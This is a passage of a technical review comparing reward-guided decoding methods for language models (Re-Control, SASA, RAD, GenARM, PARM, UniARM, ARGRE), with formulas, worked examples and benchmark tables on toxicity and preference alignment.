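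Kong and colleagues call Re-Control's strongest rival "controlled decoding", but it applies a sequence-level reward model to unfinished text, as ARGS does. They tested a trained prefix scorer separately. When Re-Control and the ARGS-like method both took about 155 minutes, Re-Control had a win rate of 75% and the ARGS-like method had 62%. Re-Control can also generate many responses in parallel, and with 32 at a time it took almost the same time as unguided generation.

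As α grew and the edits became stronger, the average reward first rose and then fell, while diversity and coherence dropped to almost zero. Kong and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which the edits exploit errors in the value network. Large steps probably also push the hidden state into regions the base model never reaches by itself, where the network has no training data. Kong and colleagues chose α and n by testing values on 1,000 held-out examples and taking the pair with the highest total of reward, diversity and coherence.

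The value network is small, but its training set is large. According to *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), Kong and colleagues gathered hidden states and rewards using 349,000 prompts from SHP, a collection of human preferences between Reddit replies. One 100-token response per prompt would produce about 35 million hidden states. At 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number, these would take up nearly 290 gigabytes. A reward model supplied the rewards, so no new human labels were needed.

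### SASA: a straight boundary through the hidden states

*Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden states in a simpler way. Its method, SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), runs labelled comments through the base model, keeps the hidden state of each comment's last token, and computes the boundary that best separates the toxic states from the others. It needs no sampled completions and trains no additional neural network.

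Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of the non-toxic comments, μ₂ that of the toxic ones, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within each group. If both groups follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, the best boundary is flat and has an exact formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2, b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

The vector w points from the toxic side to the non-toxic side, and b lies on the boundary. The signed distance of a prefix s with candidate token v added is

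m(s, v) = w · ( h(s, v) − b ) / ‖w‖,

where h(s, v) is the hidden state after the longer prefix. It is positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side.

SASA doesn't use this distance directly as a reward. It first converts the candidates' distances into positive numbers that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Call the result π(v). The guided probability of each token is then proportional to

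p(v | s) · exp( β · π(v) ).

Ko and colleagues prove that this choice maximises the average of π minus 1/β times the divergence from the base model. They apply the familiar proof for whole responses to a single token, so the result establishes the best trade-off for the next step but does not cover how the finished text will turn out.

The conversion cancels b, which shifts every candidate's distance by the same amount, so the guidance depends on the direction w but not on the position of the boundary. It also makes the strength of the guidance depend on the number of candidates. With one candidate at distance −2 and one at +1, the values of π are 0.05 and 0.95, and at β = 10 the better token gains a factor of about 8,500 over the worse one. If 18 more candidates are at +1, each good one has a π of only 0.052, and the factor falls to 1.6. This helps to explain why Ko and colleagues use strengths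 of up to 500. It also means that the same β probably steers more strongly where the base model has few plausible continuations.

### SASA against RAD

The labels came from the same two million news comments on which Deng and Raffel trained RAD. Ko and colleagues counted a comment as non-toxic only if its toxicity score was exactly 0, which gave 1,401,758 non-toxic and 597,754 toxic comments. By that standard 30% of the comments are toxic, compared with 8% under the usual one. A comment that only one annotator found toxic therefore gets the same label as a severely abusive one.

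They compared the two methods on Llama-2 7B, using the non-toxic prompts that Deng and Raffel used and the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, which consistently draws toxic text from several models.

| Prompts | Method | Worst toxicity per prompt, average | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | No guidance | 0.323 | 19.0% | 5.14 |
| Non-toxic | RAD, β = 500 | 0.143 | 2.7% | 6.41 |
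| Non-toxic | SASA, β = 100 | 0.146 | 3.5% | 7.34 |
| Non-toxic | SASA, β = 500 | 0.101 | 2.1% | 7.59 |
| Challenging | No guidance | 0.870 | 97.4% | 5.28 |
| Challenging | RAD, β = 300 | 0.550 | 58.0% | 6.86 |
| Challenging | RAD, β = 500 | 0.481 | 49.9% | 7.33 |
| Challenging | SASA, β = 100 | 0.528 | 56.9% | 7.03 |
| Challenging | SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |

Ko and colleagues emphasise the challenging prompts, where SASA at its strongest setting beats RAD on both toxicity and perplexity. On the non-toxic prompts, SASA reaches a lower toxicity than RAD at any tested strength, but at equal toxicity RAD's text has the lower perplexity. The same holds on GPT-2 Large, where RAD at β = 300 has a toxicity of 0.134 and a perplexity of 9.36, and SASA at β = 100 is worse on both, at 0.152 and 11.12. Neither method dominates, which is a respectable result for SASA because it uses a formula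 and needs no training loop.

SASA's advantage over RAD on the challenging prompts varies with the kind of toxicity. At β = 500, SASA reduced Perspective's score for threats from 0.308 to 0.024, compared with 0.099 for RAD. For profanity, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.380 and 0.392. Some of SASA's failures contain a single swear word in an otherwise mild sentence. When Ko and colleagues also banned 403 words, the average worst toxicity fell from 0.426 to 0.178, but perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7.

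SASA cut the share of challenging prompts with a toxic continuation from 89.2% to 17.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. On the untuned Llama-2, it only lowered the share to 44.7%. Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the hidden states more informative about toxicity. The newer model may also just have had more harmless alternatives among its likely tokens.

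Generating the Llama-2 texts took 2.9 hours without guidance, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD, though Ko and colleagues ran RAD without the stored vectors that make it efficient. SASA used slightly more memory than RAD on this model (17.3 GB versus 16.7 GB).

### Fewer labels, but one scorer per base model

Using hidden states should reduce the need for labels, because a language model has already learned to predict the next token from enormous amounts of unlabelled text, and its hidden state has to contain whatever it uses for that prediction. If an insult is likely to follow "you people are", the hidden state after "are" should already contain some sign of it. A small network or a linear boundary then only has to detect that sign, whereas RAD requires fine-tuning a whole language model.

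SASA and Re-Control don't test this expectation, since they use two million labels and hundreds of thousands of scored responses. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, because its reward models were trained on only 1,000 labelled examples per task. Like NExT-Guard, the method uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states into features. Liu, Li and colleagues selected 128 features typical of preferred responses and 128 typical of rejected ones. They then trained a small network to score a response from how strongly its last hidden state pointed in the directions of those 256 features.

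With Gemma-2-9B, this picked the safer response in 94.4% of test pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. Most of the reward models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 1,000 examples did worse. Selecting features made little difference on this test, as the same network scored 94.7% with the full hidden state and 93.0% with randomly chosen directions. Information about safety seems to be spread widely through the hidden state and easy to extract. The full hidden state did slightly worse than the selected features when Liu and colleagues used the scores to filter the model's own text, so the selection may help on unfamiliar text. All of these tests used complete responses, and it is harder to predict from a prefix whether a response will become unsafe.

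SASA's published formula wouldn't work with so few labels, because it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that inverse doesn't exist unless there are more than 4,096 comments. Ko and colleagues' version for paired texts, which uses the differences between the two hidden states, has the same limitation, so the 2,000 pairs in ARGRE's main experiments would be too few. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix is a standard remedy, but then someone has to choose the constant.

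A scorer that reads hidden states also works with only one base model. Two models can have hidden states of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same coordinate means different things in each. To replace the base model with SASA, the developer only has to run the same labeled comments through the new model and recompute the boundary. Re-Control needs new hidden states and a newly trained value network. Any gap in the base model's knowledge also limits the scorer, which can't distinguish a recent slur from a harmless word if the hidden states don't. Neither method can guide a model whose owner provides only its text output.

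## Rewards written as token probabilities: GenARM

RAD, Controlled Decoding and Re-Control train a network to predict a single number for each prefix. GenARM, which Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, trains a second language model and uses its next-token probabilities as rewards. This model learns from ordinary preference pairs, without comment scores or sampled completions.

### A second language model as the scorer

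Write p for the base model's probabilities and π for those of the second model, the scorer. The reward of a response is the log of the probability that the scorer assigns to it, which is a sum over tokens:

r(x, y) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to complete responses, just as for a sequence-level reward model:

loss = −log σ( βr · log π(y⁺ | x) − βr · log π(y⁻ | x) ),

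where βr is a constant. During generation, the program runs each model once on the prefix s, multiplies each token's base probability p(v | s) by π(v | s)^(1/β), and rescales the products to add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "you people are", and the base model gives "idiots" a probability of 0.3 and "wrong" 0.2. If the scorer gives them 0.02 and 0.10, the products at β = 1 are 0.006 and 0.02, so "wrong" becomes 3.3 times as likely as "idiots", or about 17 times as likely at β = 0.5.

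Both βr and β affect the guidance strength. If training fully succeeds, βr · log π equals the reward behind the labels plus a constant. Up to a constant, log π is therefore that reward divided by βr, and the sampler divides it again by β. Xu and colleagues used βr = 0.05 and β = 1 in their main experiment. These values would give a guidance strength of 20 on the scale of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, although the strength is probably lower after a single pass over the training data.

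With the same data and a seven-billion-parameter network, training the scorer took 12,162 seconds, compared with 11,722 for a sequence-level reward model. The scorer has about 2% more parameters because its last layer outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues show the token rewards for two answers to a question about dealing with people who disagree. A scorer trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". But a log probability also reflects how predictable a word is, so a harmless but unusual word gets a low reward too.

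### Every added token lowers the reward

A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and adding a token can never raise a response's total reward. This favours short responses. Suppose an untrained scorer gives tokens an average log probability of −2. A preferred response of 100 tokens then has a reward of −200, and a rejected one of 50 tokens has −100. With βr = 0.05, the scaled difference in reward is −5, so the scorer initially gives the correct order a probability of only 0.7%.

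To reverse the order, training has to make the tokens of the long response more predictable or those of the short one less predictable, so part of what the scorer learns from this pair is a correction for length. It is worse when the toxic response is the longer one, because the loss is then near zero from the start and the scorer learns almost nothing from the pair.

Length matters less directly during generation because the sampler never adds up the rewards. At each position, it compares candidate tokens, including the end marker, using a single log probability for each. The scorer can shorten or lengthen a response only through the probability it gives the end marker at each step.

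### How the reward differs from DPO's

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses nearly the same loss to retrain the base model itself. Its reward is a ratio:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / p(y | x) ) + a constant for the prompt,

where π is the model in training and p is the base model before training. At the start the two are identical, so the log ratio is 0 for every response, whatever its length.

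GenARM leaves out the division by p. If its scorer starts as a copy of the base model, guidance at β = 1 initially squares every base probability, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Some of GenARM's effect may come from this sharpening, which makes text more predictable even if the scorer has learned nothing from the labels.

Xu and colleagues point out that their scorer can guide a larger model after training or work alongside other scorers, whereas DPO fixes the base model before training. The models must share a vocabulary, because the program multiplies their probabilities token by token.

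DPO's ratio has an advantage of its own. At the optimum, its value for each token is exactly the correction that exact guidance makes.

### Any reward can take this form

Restricting rewards to log probabilities looks like a serious limitation, but Xu and colleagues prove that it loses nothing for complete responses. Take any reward r(x, y) and subtract the log of a sum over all possible responses z:

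r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − log Σ exp( r(x, z) ).

The values of exp(r̂) are positive and add up to 1, so r̂ is the log of a probability distribution over responses. Any such distribution can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss and in the formula for guiding whole responses. Both rewards therefore fit the labels equally well and lead to the same guided distribution.

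This form is also unique. If log π₁ and log π₂ differ by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt, then π₂ = π₁ · exp(f(x)). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)), so f(x) = 0 and the two distributions are the same.

The proof assumes that the sum is finite, which a length limit guarantees. It also assumes that the network can represent any distribution, but this holds only within the rank limit that Troshin and colleagues describe.

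Rashid and colleagues objected to ARGS because labels on complete responses leave the token rewards undetermined. GenARM avoids this problem by writing token rewards as log probabilities. These can't be positive, and the probabilities of the possible next tokens after every prefix must add up to 1. Once every complete response has a reward, there is only one way to divide those rewards among the tokens that meets these conditions.

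### The sampler works one token at a time

Exact guidance needs a different division. In the running example, the base model turns toxic 90% of the time after "you" and 10% of the time after "they". Suppose there are only four possible replies, one toxic and one clean after each opening. Clean replies have a reward of 1 and toxic replies have a reward of 0, with βr = 1 and β = 0.5.

Exp(r) is 2.72 for a clean reply and 1 for a toxic one. These values add up to 3.72 for the two replies that begin with "you", and also for the two that begin with "they". The scorer therefore gives each opening a probability of 0.5, so it does not guide the choice of first word. At the next step, it gives the clean ending 0.73 and the toxic ending 0.27. The sampler squares these probabilities and multiplies them by the base probabilities, so it writes a toxic reply 55% of the time after "you" and 1.5% of the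 time after "they". Overall, 28% of replies are toxic, compared with 12% under exact guidance.

The sum in the theorem counts each possible reply once, however rarely the base model writes it, so the base model's tendency to turn toxic after "you" does not affect the scorer. With three possible clean replies after "you" instead of one, the scorer would give "you" a probability of 0.71. The sampler would then favour "you", even if the base model almost never wrote any of the three.

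The theorem still holds. Multiplying the base probability of each of the four replies by the square of its scorer probability, and rescaling once, gives exactly 12% toxicity. GenARM's sampler instead rescales after every token. At the second step, its products add up to 0.12 after "you" and 0.49 after "they", and rescaling turns both totals into 1. Exact guidance would use the original totals to weight the choice of first word, giving "you" a probability of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.49), or about 0.195.

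In general, the exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by two factors:

π(v | s)^(1/β) · the average of π(rest | s, v)^(1/β) when the base model writes the rest.

GenARM uses the first and omits the second, which contains the expected effect of later tokens. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) makes the same distinction between a global product of experts, which rescales once per complete text, and a local one, which rescales at each step.

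Sequential Monte Carlo can narrow the gap. A program writes several responses in parallel, weights them by the totals that rescaling discards, and periodically replaces low-weight responses with copies of high-weight ones. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies this technique to combinations of language models. According to the paper, the simpler method of weighting finished texts approaches the right distribution as the number of texts grows, but is biased for any finite number. Both methods lose the speed GenARM gains from writing only one response, because they must write many to deliver one.

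The 28% figure describes a scorer trained perfectly on unlimited data, and a real one may do better. If nine in ten toxic replies in the training pairs begin with "you", the first updates lower the probability of "you" along with the other words in those replies. That probability would return to 0.5 only after the scorer also learned from enough of the rare clean replies that begin with "you". Incomplete training can therefore guide the first word in the right direction, but the theorem guarantees neither this effect nor its size.

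### The scores as advantages

Xu and colleagues also offer a second interpretation, in which each token's score does take later tokens into account. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the difference between the outcome expected after taking it and the outcome expected from acting optimally. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a version of the theory that also rewards randomness, with weight α. In that version the optimal advantage has a simple form:

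A(s, v) = α · log π*(v | s),

where π* is the optimal policy, meaning the best way to choose the next token.

Hejna and colleagues then assume that people prefer the text with less regret. Regret is how far the text's choices fall short of the best available ones in total, which equals the negative sum of the advantages. Putting the formula for A into a Bradley-Terry loss gives GenARM's loss, with α in place of βr. They prove that training on unlimited preferences that fit this assumption recovers the optimal policy.

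One interpretation assumes that annotators compare the total reward of two texts, and the other assumes that they compare the quality of the decisions that produced them. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a task that gives a reward only when the agent reaches a goal. Two unfinished attempts both receive no reward, but one moved towards the goal and the other moved away. Someone who judges by reward would be indifferent between them, while someone who judges by regret would prefer the first.

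*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports evidence that regret describes human preferences better than summed reward does. However, those preferences were about short drives in a simulated delivery game on a grid, which is a very different task from judging text.

The two assumptions make the same predictions for GenARM's training data. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that the regret model reduces to the reward model when two sequences start from the same state, both run to the end and involve no chance events between steps. Two finished responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so we can't tell from such pairs which assumption is correct. Knox and colleagues also apply the regret view to whole replies in a conversation, but leave open how to choose the tokens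 within a reply.

Labels on unfinished text could distinguish the two, but the result might depend on how researchers ask for the labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) again used the delivery game and trained people to judge by reward or by regret. These people closely followed the intended model. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only in some settings.

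Even if annotators do judge by regret, the result in the running example doesn't change. The advantage scores a token by looking ahead to what an optimal writer could achieve, not to what the base model is likely to write. An optimal writer can finish a reply as cleanly after "you" as after "they", so both openings get the same score.

### GenARM against its rivals

Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with several methods on HH-RLHF. The base model was the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B from the ARGS experiments, and the scorer started from the same model. Each method was used to generate answers of at most 128 tokens to 300 test prompts, and GPT-4 rated the answers in pairs.

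Transfer-Q, a rival method introduced in *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), takes ten likely next tokens at each step, completes the response after each one, and scores the results with a sequence-level reward model. Both the candidate tokens and the completions come from a model already trained on preferences, for example with DPO. Transfer-Q therefore measures the effect of later tokens, which GenARM does not, but it uses only one completion per candidate, and that completion comes from the preference-trained model rather than the base model. Another rival, cascade reward sampling (CARDS), generates short segments and uses a sequence-level reward model to accept or reject them.

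| GenARM against | GenARM wins | Ties | GenARM loses | Rival's time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 7.74 s |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 130.53 s |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 87.09 s |
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | not given |

GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens, about one-eighteenth of Transfer-Q's time. Its lead over ARGS is far too large to be chance, which is good evidence that learning rewards token by token helps. Its small lead over DPO is weak evidence that GenARM is better, because with 300 prompts a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the gap between wins and losses.

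The Transfer-Q result calls for more caution. Transfer-Q won or tied against DPO on only 36% of prompts in this test, compared with 70% to 77% in three tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, which used other models. Shortened completions may explain part of the difference. To save time, the implementation that Xu and colleagues used generated only 20 new tokens after each candidate, so the reward model was again often scoring unfinished text.

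### A small scorer for a large model

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter scorer on UltraFeedback and used it to guide Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested the guided models on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The scorer adds only about a tenth to the largest model's computation per token, whereas using DPO would mean retraining all 70 billion parameters.

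Each method's score was its win rate against the unguided 7B model. GenARM beat ARGS at every model size, and it also beat best-of-16 (best-of-K with 16 complete responses). It did better than DPO at 7B and almost as well at 13B. At 70B, GenARM achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement. The 70B run used a compressed model to save memory.

When answers were compared with GPT-4's, best-of-16 overtook GenARM, and even the 70B DPO model, on the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for graders' preference for long answers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's short answers, which the correction favours in a comparison with GPT-4's much longer ones. GenARM still won on the uncorrected win rate and in direct comparisons with best-of-16.

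Both experiments used large preference sets (HH-RLHF alone has about 160,000 prompts), and neither measured toxicity separately. They don't show how well GenARM learns from a few thousand pairs, the setting in which Xiao and colleagues later compared it with ARGRE.

### Several aims at once: PARM and UniARM

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. GenARM handles this by training a separate scorer for each aim. The sampler raises each scorer's probability to a power that sets the weight of its aim, then multiplies the results by the base probability. A user can change the weights without retraining, but each additional aim requires running another model at every step. The scorers are also trained separately, so their combined effect may not match the weights the user chose.

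*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate scorers with a single one that takes the weights on the aims as an input. It leaves the original network unchanged and adds a product of three small matrices, B · W · A, to some of its layers. Part of W is the same for all users, and the rest is computed from the weights on the aims. Each training step draws these weights at random, calculates the GenARM loss for each aim, and takes the weighted sum of the losses.

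*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) argues that PARM's split lets features of different aims interfere with each other. Its design uses one set of added matrices to extract features for all aims, then scales and shifts each feature according to the user's weights.

Both groups tested their methods on SafeRLHF, using 8,000 training pairs with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1 and scored the responses with two reward models. Each cell in the table gives hypervolume, then mean inner product. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that at least one setting reaches or exceeds, so a larger value means better trade-offs. The mean inner product multiplies each aim's score by its weight and adds the results. It is higher when the scores follow the requested weights, but also when all scores rise.

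| Experiment and base model | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARM experiments, Alpaca-7B | 99.3 / 0.80 | 113.4 / 2.59 | |
| PARM experiments, Alpaca-65B | 114.8 / 1.81 | 121.7 / 3.46 | |
| UniARM experiments, Alpaca-7B | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| UniARM experiments, Alpaca-65B | 111.7 / 1.99 | 120.9 / 3.52 | 131.8 / 3.76 |

A single scorer given the weights beats separate ones in every row. The size of the gain is less certain, because GenARM's inner product on the 7B model was 0.80 in one set of experiments and 1.78 in the other, although its hypervolume barely changed. Lin and colleagues also ran GenARM with βr = 0.01 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Xu and colleagues had originally used 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for the gain, though, since GenARM's first author also worked on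 PARM.

UniARM's training includes an extra loss on a combined label, made by weighting the scores of reward models. Reward models also score the results, so this loss could give UniARM an unfair advantage. But without the loss, UniARM's hypervolume on the 7B model was still 123.5, well above PARM's 109.0.

The time saved depends on the relative sizes of the models. With three aims and a 1.1-billion-parameter scorer guiding a 7B model, PARM took 39 seconds for 512 tokens and GenARM took 48. With 7B scorers and a 13B base model, PARM and UniARM both took 8.7 seconds for 128 tokens, and GenARM took 18.6.

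PARM and UniARM keep GenARM's rule for choosing the next token, so they also omit the expected effect of later tokens. They train on 8,000 pairs, far fewer than HH-RLHF contains but four times as many as ARGRE uses in its main experiments.

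## Making many training pairs from a few: how ARGRE trains its reward model

ARGRE, which Xiao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, trains a small network on its 2,000 pairs, whereas GenARM fine-tunes a second language model. Like GenARM, ARGRE scores a text by adding up token rewards, and like Re-Control, it computes those rewards from the base model's hidden states. Its new step is to turn each pair into a chain of comparisons by inserting artificial hidden states between those of the toxic text and those of the non-toxic one.

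### Where the pairs come from

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, generated the pairs with GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model. They prompted it with sentences from Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the non-toxic text, GPT-2 continued the prompt with the most probable token at each step. For the toxic text, they steered the same model with PPLM, which used a linear toxicity classifier to shift the model's activations in the direction that raised the toxicity score. The full set has 24,576 pairs.

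Texts were labelled toxic if PPLM was steering GPT-2 towards toxicity when they were generated, and nobody read the pairs to label them. The steering sometimes failed. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) prints four of the pairs, and one of the texts labelled toxic is a harmless report that national netball associations have pulled out of a tournament. The two texts in each pair were also generated differently, so a reward model could learn to prefer text that sounds like unsteered GPT-2.

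The 2,000 pairs are easy to produce only because so many comments had already been labelled. Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on 90% of a Jigsaw collection of 561,808 comments, each marked toxic or non-toxic, so the pairs depend indirectly on about half a million labels. A developer with only 2,000 human judgements would be worse off. The classifier also influences the kind of toxicity in the pairs, and the words its vector promotes most strongly are nearly all obscenities.

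### One direction from 2,000 differences

The base model reads both texts of a pair, and ARGRE takes the hidden state at the last token of each, the only one that can reflect the whole text. For pair i, ARGRE computes

δᵢ = (last hidden state of the non-toxic text) − (last hidden state of the toxic text).

Each difference reflects much besides toxicity. Many of the texts break off mid-sentence. In one of the printed pairs, the non-toxic text ends with "It", the first word of a new sentence, while the toxic text ends with a full stop. Their difference therefore includes whatever distinguishes a state at the start of a sentence from one at the end.

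ARGRE applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences to find what they have in common. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component. ARGRE uses this component, a vector d of length 1, as the non-toxic direction.

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of the vectors, which here could remove the direction ARGRE needs. Suppose four pairs have the differences (4, 2), (4, −2), (4, 1) and (4, −1), so every non-toxic text lies 4 units further along the first coordinate than its toxic counterpart. Without subtracting the average, PCA finds (1, 0), the direction of this shared shift. Subtracting the average, (4, 0), leaves only the second coordinate, so PCA finds (0, 1) instead. Xiao and colleagues do not say in the main text which version they use.

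Uppaal and colleagues found a different problem with raw differences. Their method, ProFS, finds toxic directions in the differences between paired texts and removes them from the base model's weights. On GPT-2 Medium, they associate the strongest direction in the raw differences with punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the". When they removed this direction from the weights along with the others, the model wrote nonsense, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 94.9 instead of 32.5. They therefore take it out of the differences before looking for toxic directions. ARGRE uses the first component directly, so its direction could also partly reflect common words. However, ProFS works at several layers, so its results may not carry over to ARGRE.

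The choice of d does not depend on which text in a pair is labeled toxic, provided that PCA does not subtract the average. Swapping the labels turns δ into −δ, which lies along the same line. Uppaal and colleagues tested this by swapping the labels of half their pairs and measuring average toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Toxicity rose only from 26.8% to 28.2% for GPT-2 Medium edited by ProFS, but from 37.6% to 51.4% for GPT-2 Medium retrained with DPO, above the original model's 48.0%. In ARGRE, wrong labels would leave the direction unchanged but would still harm the reward model, because its training depends on which text is labeled toxic.

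A direction also needs few examples. With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48.0% to 30.6%, while DPO only reached 47.4%. Uppaal and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If a single direction carries the toxicity and the noise is random, the error in the estimated direction is at most a constant times

1/√N + 1/√D,

where N is the number of pairs and D the length of the hidden state. For D = 4,096, the sum is 0.116 with 100 pairs and 0.038 with 2,000. Twenty times the data cuts the bound only to a third, so ARGRE's direction may already be usable with 100 pairs.

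### Filling in the points between

ARGRE next inserts N artificial states between the two texts at every token position (N from here on counts these points). Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the hidden states of the non-toxic and the toxic text at some position. The k-th artificial state is

h⁺ + k/(N + 1) · [ d · (h⁻ − h⁺) ] · d.

The expression in square brackets is the distance between the two states along d. Each artificial state therefore starts from the non-toxic state and moves part of the way towards the toxic one, but only along d.

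In a two-dimensional example, let d be (1, 0), the non-toxic state (2, 1) and the toxic state (−2, 3). The distance along d is −4, so three artificial states divide it into steps of −1. The chain is (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−2, 3), and ARGRE treats each state as less toxic than the next. This gives four comparisons:

| Less toxic | More toxic | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
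| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 3) | (1, −2) |

The first three differ only along d, so the last comparison contains the whole difference in the second coordinate. In a real hidden state with thousands of coordinates, this last difference is probably by far the largest, because the two texts usually have different words at the same position.

Xiao and colleagues use seven artificial states, so each pair of texts yields eight comparisons. Their 2,000 pairs become 16,000 comparisons, and in 14,000 of these the two states differ only along d. The artificial states are vectors that, in general, no text would produce.

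The two texts share a prompt, so their hidden states are identical there, and so are the artificial ones. After the prompt, the texts may have little in common at a given position. In another printed pair, the prompt "A television advertisement, featuring" is followed by "President" in one text and "Snoop" in the other. ARGRE still uses the same direction, taken from last tokens, at every position. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Aware Editing of Internal Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that ignoring differences between tokens skews the direction and makes editing strength inflexible. Xianglong Liu is an author of both papers.

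At some positions, the toxic text may even lie further in the non-toxic direction than its counterpart, for instance where it contains a polite word. The artificial states at that position then move the wrong way. ARGRE can tolerate some of these errors because it compares totals over whole texts.

### The network and its loss

The reward model is a network with two layers. It reads one hidden state, computes 1,024 intermediate numbers and combines them into a single score. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 4.2 million weights, an eighth of the value network in Re-Control's design. The reward of a text is the sum of its token scores:

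R = r(h₁) + r(h₂) + r(h₃) + …

For an artificial member of the chain, the sum runs over its artificial states. Training then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair of neighbours in the chain:

loss = −log σ( βr · (R of the less toxic − R of the more toxic) ).

Xiao and colleagues set βr to 0.05, so the total rewards must differ by 20 for the network to assign the assumed order a probability of 73%. They train the network for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.0005. The base model needs to process each text only once to produce the hidden states.

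### What the extra comparisons add

The chain's effect is easiest to see with a simpler scorer than ARGRE's, one that multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. With weights w₁ and w₂, the reward gap for the original pair in the example is 4w₁ − 2w₂. The gaps in the chain are w₁, w₁, w₁ and w₁ − 2w₂, which add up to the same amount.

If both weights start at 0, the first update from the chain moves them in the same direction as the original pair alone would. Each of the four comparisons pushes the weights in the direction of its own difference, all four count equally, and the differences add up to (4, −2), which is also the direction the original pair gives.

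The two diverge as training continues. With the original pair, the weights keep growing in the proportion 2 to −1. With the chain, the last comparison soon has a larger gap than the others, so its loss shrinks faster and it changes the weights less. The three comparisons along d then dominate the updates. If training went on indefinitely, the weights would eventually point along (1, 0), because this direction makes the smallest of the four gaps as large as possible for weights of a given size. The scorer would then ignore the second coordinate, although the two texts differ there by 2.

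Whether this helps depends on what the second coordinate represents. If it reflects the topic, or whether a sentence has just begun, ignoring it removes noise. This is useful with only 2,000 pairs, because a network with 4.2 million weights can easily memorise such incidental patterns. But if the second coordinate reflects another kind of toxicity, such as contempt in polite words, the chain trains the scorer to ignore information that was in the original labels.

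Because ARGRE's network can learn nonlinear functions, the chain also affects how the reward changes between the two end points. The original pair fixes only their order, so the reward between them could stay flat and then jump, or even dip. The chain penalises this. Suppose the total gap is 4, with βr set to 1 for simplicity. Four equal steps of 1 give a total loss of 1.25, while a single jump of 4 and three flat steps give 2.10. Training therefore favours a reward that rises steadily from the toxic end to the non-toxic one. This is useful for steering, which moves hidden states through the space between toxic and non-toxic text, and Xiao and colleagues did find that seven artificial states worked clearly better than none. A linear scorer would not need the chain for this purpose, because its reward always changes at a constant rate along a straight line.

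Xiao and colleagues describe the method as turning sparse annotations into dense training signals, but the added signals contain no new judgement about toxicity. Nobody judged (1, 1) to be less toxic than (0, 1). Their order follows from the assumption that reward rises steadily along one direction, just as the order of prefixes in PARGS follows from the assumption that they inherit the label of the whole text. ARGRE's assumption can make up for a shortage of labels if it is roughly true, but if it is false, more artificial states will only repeat the error.

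### Does toxicity lie along a direction?

The assumption is a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode human-interpretable concepts as directions, or small sets of directions, in their hidden states. On this view, moving a state along the right direction strengthens or weakens the concept and changes little else.

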